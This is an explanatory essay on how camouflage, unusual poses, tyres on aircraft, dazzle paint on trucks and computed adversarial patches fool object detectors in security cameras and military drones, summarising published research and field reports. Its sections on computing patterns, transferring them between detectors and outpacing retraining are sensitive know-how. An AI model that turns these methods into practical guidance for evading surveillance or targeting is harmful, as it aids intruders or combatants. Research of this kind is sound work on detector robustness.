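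The cardboard box hides both the outline and the limbs, so the score is 0.12 whatever the values of a and b, the same as for an empty scene. The fir tree hides the person too, and its foliage can lower the score further because trees are common in empty outdoor scenes. Grass had the same effect for vehicles in the gravel-road example. If foliage contributes −2, the Marine behind the tree scores 0.02, lower than an empty street.

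Retraining can help more with a somersaulting Marine than with a person hidden by a cardboard box. Anyone labelling a picture of the somersaulting Marine will mark him as a person, so more pictures of this kind can teach the detector to find him. A labeller who sees a single frame of the cardboard box will write "box", which correctly describes everything visible. A detector that reports no person in that frame is doing what it was trained to do. Labelling such boxes as people would make the detector raise alarms at ordinary cardboard boxes, so it would be useless at a loading dock. The evidence of an intruder is the box's movement, which a simple motion alarm would detect.

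A human guard would notice something odd in all three cases. A man somersaulting towards a military robot is still obviously a man, and more suspicious than one who walks. The guard would also suspect a box that crosses a road with laughter coming from it, or a tree that has a face and was not there a minute ago. Knowing how boxes and trees normally behave lets the guard recognise the intruder even when little or nothing of the body is visible. Scharre warns that people tend to mistake performance for competence. That could happen here because a system that finds every walking Marine seems to know what a person is.

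Guards do miss people who hide well. In a Marine sniper exercise that Business Insider described separately, troops used binoculars and other optics to search a field for a sergeant in a ghillie suit, a camouflage garment that he had covered with local vegetation. Nobody found him, even after an instructor put a hand on his head. The exercise did not include a detector, so it does not compare the two. It suggests that guards have the greatest advantage over detectors against crude tricks, and that skilled camouflage can defeat both.

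Many intruders will be partly hidden, for instance by a wall that covers their legs. Partial cover can lower the product score described earlier in two ways. It removes some of the evidence that the object is a person, and it makes the position of the box less certain because the detector has to estimate where the hidden legs end. In the earlier example, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54. If the wall leaves the first two values unchanged but reduces the estimated overlap to 0.5, the score drops to 0.36 and no alarm sounds at a threshold of 0.5. The size of the effect depends on how the training data was labelled. If labellers drew boxes around only the visible part of each body, the detector does not have to estimate the position of hidden legs.

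### Familiar objects in strange poses

Computer graphics make it easy to run the comparison missing from the Marines' trial, because a researcher can turn an object without changing anything else in the picture. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus, a fire engine and a traffic light, against a plain background. They showed the pictures to Inception-v3, a Google image classifier that chooses among 1,000 labels.

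From ordinary viewpoints, the classifier named 83% of the pictures correctly. When the team chose positions and rotations at random, the median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%. Size accounts for part of the drop, because the random positions included some very close to the camera and some far away. The random rotations also produced views that are rare in practice, such as upside-down buses.

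A second test measured the effect of rotation better. The team started from poses that the classifier recognised and changed one angle at a time to a random value. The classifier typically failed in 83% of cases when the object tipped forwards or backwards, 81% when it tilted sideways, and 69% when it turned on the spot, as a vehicle does at a junction. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees.

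Poses that fool one model often fool others. Alcorn and colleagues took poses of objects that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 0.9 confidence and tested them on other networks. AlexNet and ResNet-50, two classifiers trained on the same photographs as Inception-v3, got more than 99% of them wrong. YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different collection, got 75.5% wrong on the 13 objects that it had a class for. One likely reason is that both collections mostly show objects in their usual positions, such as buses standing on their wheels. If the same holds for people, a posture that defeats one manufacturer's detector has a fair chance of defeating another's.

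The team also retrained AlexNet with the strange poses included. Its error rate on random poses of the 30 objects used in retraining fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven 3D models it had not seen before, the error rate was still 89.2%. Learning what one school bus looks like upside down helped very little with another vehicle. Similarly, retraining the detector on a week of footage of the same eight Marines somersaulting might enable it to detect those Marines but help much less with a stranger. But AlexNet dates from 2012, and the retraining used only 30 objects. A newer network trained on hundreds of examples of each kind of object could well generalise better.

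### People and networks on the same pictures

Alcorn's results do not show whether the pictures were hard for people too. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 kinds of object without a background, upright and rotated, and asked 24 Finnish students to choose between two names for each picture, so guessing would give 50%. They gave the same test to five vision networks and seven models that handle both images and text.

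| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The gap in recognition between people and the vision networks is wider than the gap in their scores, because half of all guesses are right. A viewer who recognised 34% of the objects and guessed at the rest would score 67%.

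The choice of pictures exaggerates the gap somewhat. Ollikka and colleagues selected them using another network, EfficientNet, which had got 45 of the 96 rotated pictures wrong. The five vision networks scored 54.2% on those 45, barely better than guessing, which again shows that different networks fail on the same pictures. On the other 51, a fairer subset, the gap was smaller but still large, with the networks scoring 80.0% and people nearly 100%.

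People needed time to do so well. With no time limit, they took two seconds on average, but when a picture appeared for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the networks. A guard who glances across a wall of screens may therefore lose some of the human advantage over the networks. Even at 40 milliseconds, people and networks tended to fail on different pictures. The networks all called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, probably because its legs resemble matches, while most people could tell from its overall structure that it was not one. A guard could therefore correct many of a detector's errors, but only by watching the video directly, because a guard who looks only when an alarm sounds never sees the intruders that the detector missed.

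The direction of rotation also matters. Ollikka and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on rotated photographs coped well with objects turned within the plane of the picture, like a photograph hung sideways, but still had trouble with objects turned in depth. To a fence camera, someone lying across the field of view looks like a standing person turned sideways, so training on rotated photographs might help. Someone crawling towards the camera shows mainly a head and shoulders, with the rest of the body foreshortened. Rotating a photograph of a standing person can't produce that view, so the training data would need pictures of people crawling.

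Gemini 1.5 Flash came within about one percentage point of people on the rotated objects, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 96.6%. On this test, the best general-purpose models had closed the gap with people by 2024, and models released since may do as well or better. Nobody outside Google can say why Gemini succeeded where its rivals of the time failed. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that a model given the two possible names can use them to reconsider the picture, as a person can, but they also consider that Gemini's training data may have been different.

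The result does not transfer directly to a security camera. The test showed one object on an empty background and offered two names, one of them correct. A detector has to find a person in a cluttered scene without a hint that anyone is there, usually many times a second on modest hardware. The small one-pass models that run on cameras are closer in design to the five vision networks than to Gemini.

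Neither experiment tested recognition of people, which limits the comparison with the Marines. The error rates for buses and stretchers therefore cannot serve as estimates for a crawling intruder. A modern person detector may make fewer errors on a crouching person, because image collections contain far more people than stretchers or fire engines, and in more postures. But it may do worse on other postures, because a body can bend and fold into shapes that no rotation of a rigid object produces.

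## Disguised vehicles and aircraft, and how fast detectors can be retrained

In its war with Ukraine, Russia has disguised aircraft by laying tyres on them, from 2023, and trucks by painting them with black-and-white patterns, from 2026. Nothing published suggests that anyone computed either disguise from a model, as the makers of adversarial patterns do, so both are more like the cardboard box and fir tree disguises.

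### Tyres on bombers

In late August 2023, satellite images showed strange coverings on bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. Sharper images showed they were tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* lists at least five Tu-95 and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres on top of the fuselage and, on some of the Tu-95s, along the wings. Tyres later appeared on other types of aircraft.

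Some observers thought the tyres were a physical shield against small drones. The War Zone considered it more likely that they were there to confuse missiles that recognise a target by its appearance. The timing supports this, because no tyres had appeared during Ukraine's repeated earlier attacks on the base with crude drones. They showed up around the time that Ukraine adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. Tyres also burn well, which makes them a poor shield. However, the Neptune's claimed range of about 400 kilometres was too short to reach Engels-2 without modifications, so the tyres would have been a precaution in case that range was extended.

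In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a public discussion of AI that once tyres are on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". In the remarks quoted, she said nothing about missiles or what Russia intended. She also gave no figures. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents her statement as official confirmation of the missile theory, but it supports only the narrower claim that tyres affect computer vision models.

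### Stored pictures and learned cues

These missiles may not contain a learned detector. A Ukrainian official told The War Zone that the Neptune flies to a set location by GPS, then uses an infrared camera to search for a target that matches a stored picture. Missiles of this kind generally abandon the attack if they find no match.

A simplified matching rule shows how clutter could cause that. The stored picture has 100 squares, 40 showing the bomber and 60 showing tarmac, each marked as warm or cool. The score is the number of squares that agree with the live view, minus the number that disagree, divided by 100. A bare bomber that agrees in 95 squares scores 0.90. If tyres make 20 of the bomber's matching squares look like tarmac, only 75 squares agree and the score drops to 0.50, so a missile that requires 0.70 would not attack.

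A learned detector is trained on many labelled images rather than given a stored picture of a particular bomber, so it can often recognise an aircraft at an angle or in a colour that none of those images showed. But it learned cues such as a long wing with a clean edge from aircraft without tyres on their wings. Tyres break up that edge and add a texture that did not occur on aircraft in the training data, so the confidence score can fall below the detection threshold.

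To update the missile, someone has to load a new picture, and one recent photograph might be enough until the tyres move. The layout probably changes often, because ground crews must take the tyres off before every flight and put them back afterwards. A learned detector instead needs many new examples and retraining, but it may then cope with layouts it has not seen.

### Striped trucks

Photographs of Russian military trucks with bold black-and-white patterns began to circulate in late May 2026. *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* (Khomenko) cites a 30 May report of a painted KamAZ truck. Two days later, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described two patterns, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both covered most of the truck, including the wheels.

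The paint appeared while Ukraine was stepping up drone attacks on supply roads up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Some of the drones, such as the US-made Hornet, can use learned detectors to find vehicles. The British navy used similar "dazzle" paint in the First World War to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. On trucks, the paint is apparently meant to stop a detector from recognising the vehicle.

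The broadcaster RFE/RL names forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol of Russia's invasion as obvious cues for a detector of Russian vehicles. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a detector's training data would certainly affect its performance. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, agreed, but expected any particular paint job to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain its detectors on thousands of images of painted trucks, and Russia could then change the paint. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, said that Russia kept testing new camouflage and Ukraine kept adapting, but would not discuss specifics. By July, Brave1 was claiming that Ukraine was adapting faster, according to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos*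 (2026), a Spanish version of an article from *The Economist*.

### No measurement of the paint

De Cubber and Humphreys explained why the paint could work, and their explanation fits the experiments on unfamiliar poses and new sites. Neither reported testing the paint against the drones' software, and nobody appears to have published a measurement showing that it protected trucks.

The closest thing to a field report suggests otherwise, but it is weak evidence. An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps, whose unit helped to develop the drone campaign, said in an interview published on 9 June that no Russian tactic was protecting the supply trucks effectively. Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, quotes him on nets and on guards with shotguns, but not on paint. The officer also had an interest in saying the campaign was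 working.

Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* reports that an open-source group located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. That count cannot show whether paint helps trucks evade detection, because it leaves out the trucks that drones flew over without detecting. A useful test would run the same detector on painted and unpainted trucks on the same roads and compare the detection rates.

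The effect also depends on the camera and on who is watching. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a comment from a British defence institute, mentions the quality of the sensors and algorithms, whether thermal cameras are used, and whether the paint changes the truck's heat signature. A Ukrainian publication quoted by Vesti.bg adds that an operator with a thermal camera might not notice the stripes.

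In ordinary video, the stripes make a truck easier for a person to spot, so Newdick thinks the paint is useful only where no human is likely to see it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a detector finds 90% of plain trucks and 40% of striped ones, while human operators find 50% of plain trucks and 70% of striped ones. The paint then lowers the risk from automatic search by 50 points and raises the risk from human search by 20. It helps the truck only if more than 20/70 of the drones, or about 29%, search automatically. The paint's value therefore depends on the real share of drones that do so, and Infobae reports that people still flew most combat drones in July 2026.

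### How much ordinary camouflage costs a detector

There is better evidence on older kinds of camouflage. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of uncamouflaged military vehicle and tested them on 303 real photographs of vehicles under foliage, nets or multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to work against several types of sensor. Performance fell substantially. Editing artificial foliage into the training images raised mAP on vehicles under real foliage by 20.1 points, a rough indication of how much foliage had reduced the original detector's performance.

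Most of these photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were usually still easy to see. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. A drone's detector might similarly recognise a striped truck as a truck but fail to identify it as a military one. Camouflage may do more harm when the vehicle is distant and seen from above, because it can also stop the detector from finding the vehicle at all.

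Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because they were camouflaged. This is a rough estimate of how his company's systems perform at the front, and he did not say how many targets it covered or how he counted a capture. He considered automatic targeting effective in large offensives against targets without camouflage. His remarks seem to date from March, before the striped trucks appeared, so they concern other disguises.

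### Retraining against a changing disguise

To update a detector, somebody first has to notice the new disguise, which may take a while because a missed truck raises no alarm. Drones or scouts then collect images of it, people label the vehicles in them, and engineers retrain the model and check that it still finds ordinary trucks. Finally, units load the new version onto their drones.

Suppose Ukraine notices a new pattern on the day it appears and needs 3,000 images of it, in line with Humphreys's "thousands". If drones bring back 150 usable images a day, collection takes 20 days. If labelling then takes five days, retraining and testing three, and loading the new version two, the update is ready on day 30.

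Suppose also that all trucks change their disguise at once, that the detector finds 90% of trucks in a familiar disguise and 40% in a new one, and that each update restores the full 90%. If an update takes U days and a new disguise appears every T days, the disguise works for a share U/T of the time, or all the time if U is larger than T. The average detection rate is then

90% − 50 points × min(1, U/T)

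| New disguise every | Update takes 10 days | Update takes 30 days | Update takes 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 87% | 82% | 40% |
| 90 days | 84% | 73% | 40% |
| 30 days | 73% | 40% | 40% |

Protection depends on how long an update takes relative to the time between changes of disguise. A 30-day update works well against a disguise that changes twice a year and is useless against one that changes every month. Moore described a case like those in the last column, where retraining takes six months and the opponent puts something else on the wings the next day. The Azov officer told Altman that "in three months everything can change", but he meant equipment such as navigation and control systems. If disguises changed at that pace, the middle row would apply.

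Moore wanted troops to be able to label new images themselves and send them off for retraining. This would remove one source of delay, but collecting images takes up most of the time in the example, and the update would still take 25 days even if labelling were instant. Collection takes longer when the disguise is rare. If only a tenth of the trucks had the new pattern, drones might bring back 15 images of it a day, and collecting 3,000 would take 200 days. Such a rare pattern would stay effective for longer but protect few trucks. Engineers could shorten the wait by editing the new pattern into old photographs of trucks, as Stein and colleagues did with foliage.

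The model leaves out several things that could help either side. Repainting a whole fleet takes time, and the old detector still finds trucks that haven't been repainted. Engineers can also keep images of earlier patterns in the training data, which stops Russia from going back to one of them. After learning enough patterns, a detector might rely on the truck's shape and recognise it in the next pattern without retraining. Counting on this would be risky, since Alcorn's retrained classifier learned strange poses of some objects and still failed on others. Newdick considers it unclear how hard an endless supply of patterns would be to overcome.

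Russia cannot see when Ukraine updates its detectors. It can only infer from its losses that a pattern has stopped working, which is difficult because losses also depend on the weather, the number of drones and the traffic on the roads.

### The danger to civilian vehicles

A detector that ignored paint and responded to anything shaped like a truck would not need retraining for each new paint pattern. De Cubber objects that a weapon's detector has to stay narrow. If engineers train it on military buses, he told RFE/RL, they would not want it to generalise to school buses. The two can have almost the same shape, so the detector has to tell them apart by colour and markings, which are easy to change with paint. Making it ignore colour and markings protects it against disguise but also removes much of the evidence that a vehicle is civilian.

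The roads under attack carry both military and civilian traffic. Suppose 1,000 trucks pass in a day, of which 100 are disguised military trucks and 900 are civilian. A narrow detector finds 40 of the military trucks and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones, or nine, so about 82% of the trucks it flags are military. A broader detector finds 90 of the military trucks but wrongly flags 20% of the civilian ones, or 180. It detects more than twice as many military trucks, but two thirds of the trucks it flags are civilian.

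Training a detector to look for the stripes themselves carries a similar risk, because it would rely on them as a shortcut. Newdick suggests that drones could learn to hunt the patterns, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But Marijan, an analyst quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a reprint of a France 24 article, warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Vesti.bg notes that car makers in Britain also often disguise test cars with similar patterns to hide new designs from competitors.

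Ukrainian developers rely on human approval to limit such errors. Brave1 told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. The Azov officer said that his unit has the same policy, although its drones could technically complete an attack without an operator. With the broader detector in the example, the operator would have to reject 180 civilian trucks a day to find 90 military ones, possibly while supervising several drones at once.

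## Patterns computed to hide a person from a detector

Someone with a copy of a detector can use a computer to test a pattern against it and improve the pattern over thousands of trials before printing it. Whoever painted stripes on Russia's trucks to confuse drones' detectors had to guess which ones would work. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, were the first to hide people from a detector with a computed pattern, printed on a square that a person holds in front of the body. Researchers have since computed patterns for T-shirts, whole outfits and vehicle roofs. In digital images, the best of these patterns prevent most detections. They usually work less well in print, and often fail against detectors that were not used to compute them.

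### How the search works

The attacker starts with photographs of people and a square of random colours. A program pastes the square onto each person, runs the detector and records the highest score of any box. It then calculates whether making each pixel of the square slightly lighter or darker would lower that score, adjusts all the pixels slightly to lower it, and repeats the cycle. The detector's parameters stay fixed throughout.

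A simplified example shows why computing the pattern works better than guessing. Suppose a detector gives a walking person a raw score of 2, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.88, and the person carries a pattern of 10,000 tiny cells. Each cell raises or lowers the raw score by 0.0005, depending on whether it is light or dark. If every cell is set to lower the score, the raw score falls by 5, to −3, and the confidence falls to 0.05. If the cells are set at random, about half of them raise the score, and the total change is typically about 0.05 in either direction, so the confidence barely changes. Real networks don't simply add up the effects of the cells, so the program has to recalculate after every small change to the pattern.

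Thys and colleagues compared computed squares with random noise on pedestrian photographs, using the detector YOLOv2. They counted as targets everyone YOLOv2 found in the unaltered photographs, so the detection rate started at 100%. A square of random noise lowered it to 87%, and their best computed square lowered it to 26%. The drop to 87% shows the effect of just covering part of the body.

They also tried lowering different parts of YOLO's score. Lowering only the chance that an object is a person left 78% of the detections in place, while lowering only the chance that a box holds any object left 26%. Lowering the product of the two left 39%, and YOLOv2 sometimes labeled the person as something else instead of missing them. For example, one square came to resemble a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 reported one.

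### One pattern for many views

An intruder cannot choose the exact angle, distance and light in which a camera will see the pattern. The search therefore looks for a pattern p that makes the following sum as small as possible:

E[S(x, p, t)] + α × N(p) + β × V(p)

S is the detector's highest score for photograph x when it contains the pattern altered by a random change t, such as a tilt, a change of size or dimmer light. E is the average over many photographs and such changes. N adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. V adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth patterns over fine speckle that a printer or a distant camera would blur. The weights α and β set how much evasion the attacker will give up for a pattern that survives printing.

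Averaging the detector's score over different views can change which pattern a search chooses. Suppose pattern A lowers the score to 0.1 from the front but leaves it at 0.9 from the side, while pattern B gives 0.4 from both. A search that used only frontal views would choose A, but one that averaged both views would choose B, because B's average is 0.4 and A's is 0.5. B also stays below an alarm threshold of 0.5 in both views.

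Averages can mislead attackers too. A pattern that scores 0.1 in three views and 0.9 in a fourth averages 0.3, so it looks better than one that scores 0.35 in all four, but only the pattern with the steady score would stay below the threshold in every view. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on computing textures for vehicles, gives this as one reason why earlier patterns were fragile. Its program looks for the angles, distances and lighting in which the texture does worst and improves the texture for those conditions. In physical tests, this and a more realistic simulation lowered the detector's performance by about 6% more than the best rival method did.

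A pattern designed to work across many images is less effective on each one than a pattern made for that image alone. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this difference with decals for vehicle roofs. Their target was a segmentation model, which labels each pixel of an aerial image as vehicle or something else. When they computed a separate decal for each of 24 images, all 24 attacks succeeded, and the model lost 26% of the vehicle pixels outside the decal. A single decal for all vehicles and views succeeded in ten of the 24, and the model lost only 3% of the vehicle pixels outside it. A picture in which the model misses much of the vehicle around a small decal may therefore show a pattern made for that one picture, which an intruder could not prepare in advance.

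### Attacking an unfamiliar detector

The search requires the detector's parameters, which an intruder at a warehouse would rarely have. Someone without them could submit images to the system and keep whatever changes lower the score, but outsiders can't see a fence camera's scores, and every failed attempt risks an alarm. It is more practical to compute the pattern against a public detector and hope it transfers to the warehouse's. This is plausible because networks trained on similar photographs tend to share weaknesses, as with Alcorn's strange poses.

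Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, computed patches against YOLOv2 and pasted them into photographs for seven other detectors. The table gives average precision (AP), the single-class equivalent of mAP, on a scale where 100 means the detector finds everyone it found without a patch. The computed patch is the one that worked best against YOLOv2.

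| Detector | Random noise | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (used in the search) | 92 | 16 |
| YOLOv5n | 92 | 34 |
| YOLOv5s | 94 | 44 |
| YOLOv5m | 97 | 66 |
| YOLOv5l | 86 | 69 |
| YOLOv5x | 88 | 78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95 | 71 |
| DETR | 78 | 51 |

The patch becomes less effective with each increase in size across the five YOLOv5 models. On the largest, it reduces detection performance by only about ten points more than random noise does. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* reported a similar result with patterns computed against a YOLOv10 model.

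In that 2026 paper, two small YOLO models lost about 50 points of AP, while the large YOLOv9e lost 18. Model size was only loosely related to the loss, since one of the smallest models lost just 27 points, partly because it performed worse to begin with.

Attackers can improve transfer by computing a pattern against several detectors together. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) tests such patterns on a screen, on posters and on clothing. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter version that gives most weight to whichever detector the pattern fools least, because transfer drops sharply when a pattern is used in the physical world.

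Later work supports them. Bagley and colleagues also tested transfer with a physical display, but wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". Other groups may have left out similar failures without saying so, which would make physical transfer look easier in the published record than it is.

### From a cardboard square to whole outfits

Thys and colleagues printed their square and filmed people holding it. It generally worked in the video, but they gave no success rate. The square's position mattered a good deal because the search had always placed it at the same spot on the body.

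The same square did badly on a T-shirt because cloth stretches and wrinkles as the wearer moves. Xu and colleagues filmed a shirt printed with a checkerboard, tracked how its corners shifted from frame to frame, and added these distortions to the random changes in the search. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) also allowed for the curve of the body and for parts of the pattern being hidden.

A camera can't see a pattern on the chest when the wearer turns away. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), Hu, Huang and colleagues therefore computed a texture that can cover a whole garment and made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from it. Others tried to make patterns less conspicuous to people. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes one method that searches only among pictures an image generator can produce, so the result looks more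 like an ordinary print.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, combined these aims in a shirt and trousers meant to evade drones. In searching for a pattern, they favoured military camouflage colours and rendered the wearer in many poses, at several sizes and from all sides. The table shows how often the detector missed the wearer.

| Pattern | Detector | On screen | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
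| Square by Thys and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 74% | No rate given |
| The same method, printed on a T-shirt | YOLOv2 | – | 18% |
| T-shirt by Xu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% |
| *3D Invisible Cloak* | YOLOv2 | 87% | Up to 100% standing still, 77% moving |
| Outfit by Yan and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 93% | One wearer, results only as a chart |

The 100% result is a best case for a person standing still, whose pattern hardly changes between frames. The 57% and 77% results for people in motion are more relevant to an intruder, but they also come from tests against the detector used to compute the patterns, and both are based on single frames. A system that combines evidence over time or adds a thermal camera is harder to evade.

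YOLOv2 was an old detector by 2025, and Bagley and colleagues kept it mainly to allow comparison with earlier work. Success against it is weak evidence of success against other designs. Yan and colleagues tested several methods on rendered people against Faster R-CNN. The 2019 method evaded the detector in 2.7% of cases, the 2022 texture in 12%, and their own pattern in 93%. The comparison probably favors the new pattern, because its developers ran the test and applied the older patches to a garment those patches weren't designed for. The new pattern was less effective against other detectors, evading YOLOv9 in 56% of cases and YOLOv3 in 40%.

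In the same test, the success rate depended heavily on the counting rule. The 2022 texture's 12% comes from counting a person as detected if a box overlaps the true one with an IoU of at least 0.1. When Yan and colleagues required an IoU of 0.5, the texture's success rate rose to 62%, because badly placed boxes no longer counted as detections. A badly placed box can still raise an alarm, so the 12% is the better guide for a security camera.

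### What distance, ink and cameras take away

A pattern loses detail in the image as the person gets farther from the camera. If a person 1.75 metres tall covers 35 pixels from head to foot, each pixel averages an area about 5 centimetres across. A light spot and a dark spot within the same pixel blend into a uniform grey, and any effect their contrast had on the detector's score disappears.

Bagley and colleagues measured the effect of distance by mounting a screen on life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, which let them change patterns without moving anything else. Between two and nine metres, the patterns generally became less effective as the camera moved away, but the results also varied in ways that distance alone could not explain. In a separate trial with real people, the patterns failed in most of the positions and rotations tested. Printed cloth would probably do worse at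 a perimeter, because a fence camera often has to work at far more than nine metres and a flat, glowing screen avoids the problems of ink and folds.

Printing changes a pattern's colours, which can matter a great deal to how well it works. When Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the printed colours were on average about 46% less vivid than the requested ones. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* computed splinter-shaped camouflage for synthetic people, which lowered average precision (AP) to between 0.26 and 0.29, compared with 0.59 to 0.70 for random splinters. Repainting the same shapes in a different set of camouflage colours removed most of the effect.

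An attacker can, however, account for the printer's limited colours when computing the pattern. When Shrestha and colleagues restricted the search to colours that their printer could produce, the decals became weaker against two of four detectors but stronger against three of six segmentation models. They tested whether using fewer colours or less vivid ones explained the gains, and found support for neither explanation. The printer's colour limits therefore seem to be a serious obstacle mainly for attackers who don't consider them until they print.

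The camera also alters the image, for example through sharpening, compression and automatic exposure, and an intruder may not know which detection model is in use. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) cites REAP, a benchmark for patch attacks, to argue that success with one camera or at one distance does not justify strong claims about real use. Lou and colleagues note that the simulations used to design many vehicle patterns omit changes in lighting or model them crudely, and ignore how the painted surface reflects light.

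### Printed decals seen from above

Work on patches for vehicles began soon after the first patches for people. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes how researchers extended the 2019 method to try to hide military equipment from aerial cameras and found a trade-off between a patch's size and its effect. The September 2026 study by Shrestha and colleagues uses an ordinary printed design of the same size in the same place as a control, which many earlier studies lacked.

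They tested both decals on 2,534 computer-generated views of three vehicles that were not used in the search. The table gives the share of vehicles that each detector found without a decal and missed with one. The computed decal uses the printer's measured colours.

| Detector | Computed decal | Ordinary decal |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (used in the search) | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% |
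| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% |

Most of the small effect on FCOS and YOLOv8n comes from having any decal on the roof. Even without the printer's colour limits, the best result was only 2.6 percentage points above that of the ordinary decal. Segmentation models were sometimes far more vulnerable, and one model's failure rate was 60 percentage points higher with the computed decal than with the ordinary one. A high success rate against one kind of vision model is therefore weak evidence that a pattern will work against another kind.

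Against one segmentation model, the decal also succeeded less often from greater heights, in 69% of views from 19 to 30 metres up but only 4% from 50 to 63 metres.

The team then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that matched the simulated heights. In 21 usable pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, the decal never made RetinaNet miss a vehicle. If the decal's true success rate were r, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be (1 − r)²¹, which drops to 5% at r = 13.3%. The test makes a rate above 13.3% unlikely, but it does not rule out the 12.1% that the team cites from simulation, since 21 failures in a row would happen about 7% of the time at that rate. The photographs also came from only seven poses, so they provide less information than 21 independent trials.

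Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying this limit to full-size vehicles outdoors, and the earlier studies they review disagree. Hartnett and colleagues found printed attacks on overhead detectors much harder than previous work had suggested, and Woo and Lee reported a large gap between how attacks perform on screen and in print. However, Du and colleagues put patches on and around real cars and reported that the attack still worked.

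Covering the whole vehicle gives an attacker more surface to alter than a roof decal does. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) restyled entire vehicles in photographs to match their surroundings and lowered detectors' average precision (AP) by more than 38%. They call the transfer to physical objects promising, a weaker claim than their result on images.

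### Whether real attackers would bother

Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on computed patterns often assumes an attacker who ignores easier options, such as knocking over the stop sign. Apruzzese and colleagues put the objection into a title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. (The gradient is the set of directions that the search calculates for the pixels.)

The Marines' trial partly supports the objection, since by Root's account all eight men got past the prototype without computing anything. Even the detector that Xu and colleagues designed their T-shirt to fool would detect the wearer in 43% of frames. A guard might also notice the shirt. Yan and colleagues claim that their camouflage makes wearers harder for people to spot, but they measured how well its colours matched the surroundings, not whether anyone noticed the wearer.

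Defenders of the research can reply that a computed pattern measures a detector's weakness even if no burglar ever wears it. If a square on the body removes three quarters of a detector's detections, and random noise removes only 13%, then the detector depends on cues that have little to do with whether a person is present. Ordinary test photographs would not have shown this. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* therefore offers its patterns as a tool for red teams and does not claim that they would hide anyone in practice.

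This reply justifies the test, but it doesn't show that the measured weakness is the one intruders will use. A detector that resists every patch could still miss a crawling person. A failed search doesn't prove that a model is safe either. The first decal that Shrestha and colleagues computed against one segmentation model succeeded in 0.5% of cases, almost the same rate as an ordinary decal, so the model looked immune. After they corrected a fault in the search, the rate rose to 5.9%. A detector is therefore at least as weak as a computed attack shows, and may be weaker.

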